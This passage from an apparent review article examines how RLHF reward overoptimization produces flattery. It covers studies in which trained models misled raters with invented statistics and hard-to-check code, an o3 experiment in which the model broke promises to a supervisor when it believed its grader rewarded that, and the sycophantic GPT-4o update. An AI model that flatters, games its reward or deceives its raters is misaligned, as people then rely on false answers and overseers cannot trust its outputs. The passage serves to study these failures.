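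An average over all prompts can hide a large increase in flattery on some of them. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes 30% of the time. Stronger selection cuts this to 15% on 65% of prompts but raises it to 50% on the other 35%. The overall rate falls to about 27%, so a developer comparing the two settings would record an improvement. These figures are invented, but the split between prompts is close to what the researchers found.

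Shapira and colleagues also worked out how raters' preferences create the reward gap. For each pair with one agreeing and one correcting response, they took the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, the sign of the average log-odds determines which group gets the higher average reward. That group may not be the one raters favor in most pairs. Suppose raters choose an agreeing response over each of nine clumsy corrections 60% of the time, but over an excellent correction only 1% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 nine times and −4.60 once, for an average of −0.09. Corrections would then earn slightly more reward on average, even though raters favor the agreeing response in nine of the ten pairs.

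Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that flattery gets more reward when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person may hold the mistaken belief that a flattering response agrees with. If they are right, this is a concern for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and for Bai and colleagues' data, which came from crowdworkers rating their own conversations.

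### Flattery at earlier stages of training

Flattery also has sources other than preference fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. They also describe earlier work by Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that RLHF models tailored multiple-choice answers to users who introduced themselves as holding a particular view.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that early measurements found flattery in pretrained models too. They tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families and found two forms of flattery with different origins. One form, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every checkpoint with further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained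 models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

Further training includes supervised fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that preference training is the cause. Pretrained models also haven't learned to hold a conversation, so some of the change may come from learning to respond to objections at all.

The effect of β on flattery depends on where the flattery comes from. A large β limits any flattery that the reward would add, but it also preserves any flattery already present in the reference model.

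In a related experiment, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 model acted on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so it was not preference fine-tuning. They trained some copies of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and other copies on documents in which the reverse was true. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

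| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The invented belief made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points late in training. On 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more as training continued, though the size of the trend varied. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the model's choices changed much less during training.

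When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a policy that does whatever it believes the grader rewards looks the same as one that follows the developer's intentions, so ranking a sweep by the grader's score can't distinguish them. The experiment doesn't show whether preference fine-tuning, whose rewards are much less precise, has the same effect.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

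The strongest evidence that training can mislead raters comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In this study, people checked a model's answers from before and after PPO, on tasks with known correct answers.

In one task, the model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for each answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could run the programs and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Each task used 250 questions and a model with 7 billion parameters.

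The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The table's figures for approval of wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, judged arguments | Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
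| Change in overall approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before PPO | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after PPO | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before PPO | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after PPO | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. After training with the first reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two possible answers.

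Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Nor were the averages driven by a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the case, made more errors after the training. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less, so the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

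The trained question-answering model invented evidence that raters found believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. It also contradicted itself less often in its arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, and incorrect programs often passed all the tests the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's full tests and the original model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's passed every test the student tried.

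The programming result partly reflects how the researchers designed the reward. They had no large set of human ratings for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, after noticing that students usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves. This reward correlated with students' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 versus 0.63). But a reward model trained on real verdicts might have had different weaknesses.

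The models were small by current standards, and the raters had little time to judge hard material. The study also compared each trained model only with its starting point, so it doesn't show how the effect varies with β or the number of steps.

### Quick approval and considered judgment

People accepted wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' models more often after training, although descriptions of overoptimization often suggest that it produces text humans would reject. The fridge summary does fit that description, since no labeler would prefer it. Whether people reject an answer depends on how much time they have and what they can check. Three to five people without a time limit had settled the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful readers could correctly judge answers that hurried readers misjudged.

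Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose honest responses. The crowdworkers still often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have caught with one click. RLHF on these ratings did improve the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test that includes common misconceptions. Quick ratings can therefore make a model more truthful overall while still rewarding false details that raters don't check.

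People who judge answers quickly may also prefer longer ones. In *AlpacaFarm*, human raters gave a PPO model with 7 billion parameters a win rate of 55.1% against an older OpenAI model, and gave ChatGPT 52.9% against the same model. The difference is within the margin of error, but the researchers did not believe their model was as good as ChatGPT. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated raters preferred longer ones.

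Replacing an AI judge with quick human votes would remove faults peculiar to the AI, such as a preference for its own writing, but not weaknesses that people share with it. Wen and colleagues' second reward model learned from people's votes on Chatbot Arena, and raters approved 70% of the resulting policy's wrong answers. Giving raters more time when collecting the training data wasn't enough either. The first reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and it led to the largest increase in raters' errors.

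Developers who read samples from the leading candidates can be misled too, just as human raters can. Reading samples exposed Liu and colleagues' self-praising policy, but Wen and colleagues warn that it may not expose a policy that has learned to sound right.

Users may also like flattery at first and tire of it later, which a few minutes of checking can't show. Shapira and colleagues cite research suggesting that people trust a system less if it rarely challenges their mistakes, and a vote on a single answer might miss this. Direct evidence was scarce when Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and concluded that research on flattery did not evaluate how people perceive the responses.

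Careful judgments are expensive. Detecting a 52% preference rate requires 2,500 comparisons, which would take more than 400 hours at ten minutes each. At the $21 an hour that crowdworkers typically earned in *AlpacaFarm*, comparing two configurations would cost nearly $9,000. Larger effects can be detected with far fewer judgments, and Wen and colleagues found the effects they reported with about 150 hours of human work.

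## Released models chosen on approval scores

Companies with popular chatbots can test candidate models on their own users. OpenAI did this before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. Users in the test seemed to like the update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of its general release because it flattered people.

### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company updated its models. OpenAI tested many small changes to training separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated the result. Training included reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked a response.

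Each candidate then went through automatic evaluations, safety tests and informal testing by experienced staff. Finally, a small share of users got the new model in an A/B test. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired responses and how they used ChatGPT.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

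The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior discouraged flattery, but its launch process did not test for it. OpenAI had to choose whether to act on the testers' unease or the users' approval, and it released the update.

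The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users quickly complained that the model praised them absurdly. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It later acknowledged that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

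### What went wrong in training

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses, so the new signal based on it probably encouraged flattery.

Changes that pass when tested separately can fail when combined. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a flattering response 1 point below a balanced one, and each of three changes raises the flattering response's score by 0.4 points. With any one change, the flattering response is still 0.6 points behind. At a β of 0.1, the exact solution of the training objective makes the ratio of flattering to balanced responses about 400 times lower than in the reference model. With all three changes, the flattering response is 0.2 points ahead, and the ratio is about 7 times higher than in the reference model.

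In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to overoptimize. A thumbs-down usually follows an obvious failure, but he wonders whether the people who regularly click thumbs-up are typical users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a similar explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times and report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to putting too much weight on conversations that users had liked.

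### What went wrong in selection

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with "slightly different recipes". They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and tested those on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

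The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss flattery. According to OpenAI, however, the expert testers never explicitly raised flattery. In both accounts, people who read the responses noticed something that the scores did not show.

The evaluations used to narrow down the candidate models did not measure flattery, and the user test probably rewarded it. Users in that test also rated answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes flattery more rewarding. Lambert quotes John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, making the same point.

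Training probably did more than selection to create the flattery, though selection was OpenAI's last chance to reject the flattering model. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that A/B testing has little power to shape a model because each proposed update yields only one bit of information, a yes or a no. Choosing one of five finalists yields at most 2.3 bits, whereas a reward signal can influence every response the policy writes during training.

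OpenAI has described its reward signals and its launch decision, but not a sweep of β or learning rates. The "recipes" may have differed in such settings, but OpenAI doesn't say so in either account. The case therefore shows that user approval favored flattery when OpenAI chose a reward and a model to release, not when it chose training settings. Choosing a reward is related to choosing settings, since doubling the weight on one reward signal changes that signal's effect as much as halving β would.

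In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help, but only with a suitable measure of satisfaction. HH also did better on daily return visits, so choosing by that measure would have favored it too.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI did not want to go back to an earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

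### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also collect public votes on Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of chatbots by 2025. In April of that year, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick.

Meta released a different version for download. Lambert noted in the commentary *Llama 4* that the Arena model behaved very differently from the Maverick available elsewhere. The released model ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal.

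LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and changed its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules had not specifically prohibited customized models. Meta had also labeled the model experimental. It said it experimented with many versions and had optimized this one for chat.

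### Private testing and inflated scores

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many unreleased models on the Arena and published only the scores they chose. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate ranking for models that process images. Google had 10 on the main ranking. The researchers identified the developers by asking the anonymous models who had trained them, so some attributions may be wrong.

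The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one company that tested 27 variants and then published a model that ranked second. The researchers could not see the other variants' scores, so they could not confirm that the company had picked the highest scorer. But they note that developers often finish with several candidates that differ in post-training methods or settings, and that a clear lead on such a ranking can decide which one becomes the official model.

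Singh and colleagues estimated how much a developer gains by publishing the best of several scores. If N variants are equally good and each gets n votes, they put the expected gain at

(347.4 / √n) · √(2 ln N)

The first factor is the standard error of one Arena score. If the variants also differ in true quality, their scores spread wider and the winner's lead grows. The table includes LMArena's own estimate from *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The last column converts each gain into the chance of beating an otherwise equal model in one comparison.

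| Estimate | Variants tested | Assumption about quality | Gain in points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, simulation | 20 | Variants differ | About 50 | 57% |
| Singh and colleagues, formula | 50 | Variants are identical | 17.7 | 53% |
| Singh and colleagues, formula | 50 | Standard deviation of 20 points | About 56 | 58% |
| LMArena | 50 | Not stated | About 11 | 52% |

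The last three rows assume 3,000 votes per variant. The formula is approximate and gives somewhat high values. The exact average for the best of 50 identical variants would be about 14 points, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena objected that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It also argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The arithmetic partly supports this. If true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, only about 5 points of the winner's 56-point lead are luck.

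As LMArena also pointed out, new votes remove the effect of luck. If a developer had tested more than 10 models at once, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes. But a lead that lasts shows only that Arena voters keep preferring the model. If they prefer it for its flattery or confident tone, more votes will confirm the lead, so the label doesn't address the problem that OpenAI had with HH.

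Singh and colleagues also tested private submissions. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is harder to attribute to luck alone, though their margins of error also overlapped slightly.

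In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of Arena data. The copy trained with no Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of Arena-Hard prompts. The copy trained with 70% Arena data won on 49.9%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the model.

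Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues believed that only some companies knew they could test many variants privately, whereas LMArena said that any developer could do so if it had capacity.

### What OpenAI changed

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add flattery tests to its launch process and treat problems with personality or honesty as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on staff judgment, even when A/B tests looked good. Anthropic had already developed such a flattery test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

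GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. It was less validating, and outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore still had a strong incentive to favor models that people enjoyed.

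When OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who preferred it to the colder GPT-5.2. OpenAI said 0.1% of ChatGPT users used GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. An average approval score can't show whether a model suits most people slightly better or a small group much better.

OpenAI now also promotes its releases on style. In May 2026, it promoted GPT-5.5 Instant as more accurate, less prone to gratuitous emoji and better at matching its answers to the scale of the task, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). These are product claims, and they don't show that OpenAI would have held back the model if its answers had been too long.

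### Grok 4.1 and later model cards

xAI's Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, shows that measuring flattery doesn't necessarily prevent it from increasing. The company had used AI models as reward models to improve style, personality and helpfulness. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), it then gave preliminary versions to a growing share of users over two weeks and ran blind comparisons. Users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time. It also took first place on Chatbot Arena, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

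xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports less favorable results. The flattery test, which comes from Sharma and colleagues, measures how often a model accepts a wrong answer that the user suggests. The dishonesty test measures how often a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

| Model | Flattery rate | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 7% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning before it answers | 19% | 49% |
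| Grok 4.1, answering directly | 23% | 46% |

The flattery rate roughly tripled, even though xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be less flattering. Without that training, the rate would presumably have been higher. The model card gives no reason for the increase, and no limit above which xAI would not have released the model. The dishonesty test has 1,000 questions, so the smaller of the two increases in that column could be due to chance.

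Preference training may not have caused the increase in flattery, because xAI also changed other parts of the training. xAI did not say whether it used the user comparisons to choose which version to release. It also reported an improvement in factual accuracy, with the direct-answering model making fewer errors when it used web search.

Later xAI cards also cover flattery. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists it among the harms xAI assesses and describes using an AI judge to lower the reward for harmful behavior during training. If a similar judge also grades the final test, a low flattery rate could partly reflect kinds of flattery that the judge misses. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, has a section on flattery but none on the length of chat answers.

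To make a flattery rate a condition of release, a developer has to do more than report it. The developer has to set a limit in advance and commit to holding back any model that exceeds it. OpenAI's promise to block launches comes closer to this, but the promise did not include a numerical limit.

### How far the cases can be trusted

These few releases became known because something went wrong or looked suspicious, so they can't show how often choosing by user approval produces a worse model. Developers don't write postmortems when this method gives them a good model, and mild flattery may go unnoticed.

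Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's account is unusually candid, but the company published it only a week after the release and called its explanation of what went wrong in training an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide an outside check, though some of their sources were anonymous and others spoke with OpenAI's approval.

The harm from the April update is also hard to isolate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. But the update was available for only a few days, and the troubling conversations had started before its release and continued for months afterward. Lambert raises the possibility that the update was a better assistant for most tasks and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate.

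None of the companies has published a controlled comparison. OpenAI could measure the effect of the thumbs reward by training a copy of HH without it and giving both models the same flattery test. Testing the other finalists would show whether users had picked an unusually flattering version or all the candidates were similarly flattering.

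## Tests of other ways to choose settings

User approval misled OpenAI twice in the GPT-4o case, first as part of the training reward and then as a test of the finished model. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing settings with a score whose faults differ from those of the training reward, by watching for signs of trouble during training, or by leaving the final choice to people. Researchers have tested parts of each approach.

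### Scores that training never used

A developer can score finished runs with a second reward model trained on separate data, or with an AI judge from another model family. Either score helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the training reward's errors.

Two reward models can share errors because they started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

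The reward models disagreed much more about which response was best. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. A model's top picks also scored lower under other reward models, and the drop was larger when the other model came from a different pretraining run. A second reward model built on the same pretrained model is therefore too lenient a check.

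Sharing preference data causes a similar problem, because every reward model trained on it can learn the same raters' biases. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their PPO policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons, and with PaLM 2, another Google model, which had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the policies drifted from the starting model.

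PaLM 2 is also an imperfect check. The policy in the dialogue experiments was a small PaLM 2 model, so the judge may have favored its writing, although any such preference should have helped the trained and untrained versions about equally. A judge from another company can still fail, as GPT-4.1 did with Liu and colleagues' self-praising policy. The experiment also compared two automatic evaluators, so it doesn't show how much more people would have liked a model chosen using PaLM 2.

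### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that a policy gains less by exploiting an error in one of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine them: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = average − λ · variance

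Here λ sets the size of the variance penalty. Suppose that three reward models score one response 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. The second response has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, because of a single high score. The first response ranks higher if we use the lowest score, 0.9 against 0.2, or the average minus the variance penalty with λ at 0.5, about 1.0 against 0.4.

Coste and colleagues used a gold judge with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the gold judge's labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% with the reversed labels. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores led to no overoptimization, but using the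 plain average led to some when labels were reversed.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced quality significantly. For the main comparison, the researchers gave each method the KL coefficient with the best final performance, which a developer without a gold judge couldn't do.

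Ensembles did less well in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, which used human preferences rather than labels from a gold judge. With best-of-n on summaries, those chosen by a single large reward model beat the supervised model's in 85.3% of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and 90% for an ensemble of five separately pretrained models. The separately pretrained ensemble was also the most resistant to overoptimization in PPO. But pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and the models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared one pretrained model.

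Taking the lowest score across the reward models did worse overall than the other methods in these experiments. It can also fail because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so a model may give the lowest score only because its constant is lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the loss that pulled each pair's scores toward a sum of zero.

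Combining scores cannot correct an error that all the reward models make. Lists rose from about 8% of dialogue answers in the preference data to roughly 50% after training with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty for disagreement would not have prevented them.

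Later results also don't show that any one way of combining scores is best. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared their reward model, InfoRM, with all three types of ensemble. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2 7B, the lowest-score ensemble came closest to InfoRM, losing 44.0% of comparisons and winning 17.7%. With Mistral 7B, the plain average came closest, losing 40.3% and winning 20.2%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons.

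### Comparing runs at equal drift or length

Developers can compare runs whose answers are about equally long, or runs that have drifted equally far from the reference model, instead of ranking runs by score alone. *ODIN* compared runs at similar lengths by plotting score against length.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared runs at equal KL by training policies with several KL coefficients and plotting reward against KL for each type of reward model. They trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL during a run. A checkpoint from partway through a run can be worse than a policy with the same KL that has trained for longer, so comparing unfinished runs may partly measure how quickly each method learns.

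KL also doesn't show whether a policy has started producing responses that its reward model judges unreliably. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, modeled which tokens could follow one another in the reward model's training data and sorted responses generated during RLHF by whether every token was possible under that model. They paired each response with one from the starting model and compared the reward model's choice with a gold judge's. The reward model agreed with the gold judge on 75.91% of pairs when all the tokens were possible, but only 58.10% when some were not. The second kind of response became more common as training went on.

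Two policies with a KL of 10 nats can therefore carry different risks. A developer could count these unfamiliar responses in each run as well as measuring KL, although Dai and colleagues used the idea to change training, not to choose among finished runs.

KL also depends on length, because it adds up over tokens. A policy that drifts by 0.05 nats per token has a KL of 10 nats over 200 tokens and 20 nats over 400. Projects also estimate KL differently. For PPO, Coste and colleagues averaged half the square of the log-probability ratio, which is accurate only when the two models are close. For a whole response with a log-probability ratio of 10 nats, the formula would give 50.

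Matching can show which of two learning rates works better at 10 nats, but even with a reliable measure, it can't show whether the model should have stopped at 5. It also doesn't correct a misleading proxy score, as Gao and colleagues' results with the KL penalty showed.

### Warning signs during training

Some researchers have looked for signs that a policy has started to exploit its reward. Miao and colleagues' InfoRM condenses each response into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, and its training encourages it to keep only information that predicts human preference. They then measured how far a response's numbers, s, were from those of the supervised model's responses:

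D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here μ is the average for the supervised model's responses, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. With only one number, D would be the distance from the average in standard deviations. The researchers flagged a response if, assuming a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the supervised model's own responses would be at least that far from the average. Their warning measure is the share of responses flagged, so a policy that has not changed from the supervised model should score about 1%.

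When four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained using PPO and an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 labeled as exploiting the reward were much further from the supervised model's responses than other responses were. Using this measure to decide when to stop a Llama 2 run gave a higher GPT-4 win rate than finishing the run or using a KL penalty.

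Miao and colleagues also used the measure to choose two settings of their method. One controls how strongly InfoRM compresses information, and the other controls how heavily training penalizes distant responses. When either setting was below 0.1, the share of flagged responses rose late in training. They chose 0.1 for both, the smallest value that avoided the rise, and those values also had the best GPT-4 win rates. They did not test the measure on β or the learning rate in an ordinary sweep.

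A developer would have to train an InfoRM model to use this measure, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation didn't reliably indicate a problem. GPT-4 checked only for repetition, excessive caution and straying off topic, so the results don't show whether the measure detects flattery or convincing errors. The measure can't rank runs by itself, since an untrained policy would have the fewest outliers. It works better as a limit on how many outliers a run can have when runs are ranked by another score.

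Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, proposed a simpler rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. The system tests each model at regular intervals, stops a run when its results decline twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. In the main test, 98.3% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing, and it stopped 99.3% of all overoptimizing runs. Its false-alarm rate was 1.5%, compared with 64.5% for a rule that stopped every RLHF run at a fixed point.

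The fixed rule stops every RLHF run, including the healthy ones, so its false-alarm rate can be 64.5% only if the calculation also counts healthy jobs from other kinds of fine-tuning, which the rule never stops. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the fixed rule's rate would be 100% and EvalStop's about 2.3%, so EvalStop's advantage is real within this test.

Zhang and colleagues simulated every job from formulas and did no actual training. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the test score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the rest, it kept rising apart from random noise. The researchers say the main validation still missing is a replay of real training records.

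Real runs may be harder to sort. Yang and colleagues' medical policies lost only 3 to 5 percentage points after their peak. More noise in the simulated scores made EvalStop less reliable:

| Standard deviation of noise | Stopped runs that were overoptimizing | Overoptimizing runs caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

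The simulation also had no runs whose quality leveled off. A run tested every 15% of training has about six scores. If its quality stays constant and the errors in its scores are independent, there is a 52% chance that the scores decline twice in a row at some point. Stopping such a run would do little harm, but it would be wrong to conclude that its settings had caused overoptimization.

EvalStop also depends on the accuracy of the test score it monitors. Liu and colleagues' policy exploited errors in its gold judge, so the judge's score rose late in training and would not have triggered EvalStop.

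### Testing the judge on the right decision

Developers often validate an AI judge by correlating its scores with a trusted set of ratings. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, showed that a judge can pass this test and still be poor at picking the best response to a prompt. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the data. Landesberg measured its usefulness for selection by

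recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

The judge recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain and found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The overall correlation was higher partly because some prompts had better responses than others, and the judge's scores reflected this. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied.

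Asking the judge to compare two responses directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The sample's 500 easy pairs, each with a deliberately unhelpful response, inflated the recovery figures. Gains were less consistent when Landesberg tested choices among four responses.

A judge that often picks the wrong response to a prompt can still identify the better configuration. The models trained with each configuration answer the same prompts, so differences in difficulty cancel, and averaging over many prompts reduces random errors. Landesberg notes that overall measures may be suitable for comparing models.

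Consistent errors don't average out over more prompts, however. Suppose that people prefer model A's answer on 60% of prompts and model B's on the rest. A judge that agrees with people 65% of the time, whichever model they prefer, chooses A on 53% of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, it will rank A first about 97% of the time. A second judge also agrees with people about 65% of the time overall, but favors B's longer answers. It agrees with people on 90% of the prompts where they prefer B and 48% of those where they prefer A. This judge chooses A on only 33% of prompts, so adding prompts would make it more likely to rank the wrong model first.

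The most relevant test is to collect human ratings for a few runs with different settings and check whether the judge ranks the runs in the same order. The runs should differ in their settings because a judge can agree with people about training methods and still lead to different settings. In *AlpacaFarm*, simulated raters ranked methods much as people did but led to a β one-tenth as large as human raters did.

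Repeating a judge's evaluation can show that its scores are consistent, but not that they match human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 responses three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%, but their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters. Stronger judges and better responses could give different results, since both judges were small and the responses came from a very weak model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The human raters also agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967.

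### Having people rate the finalists

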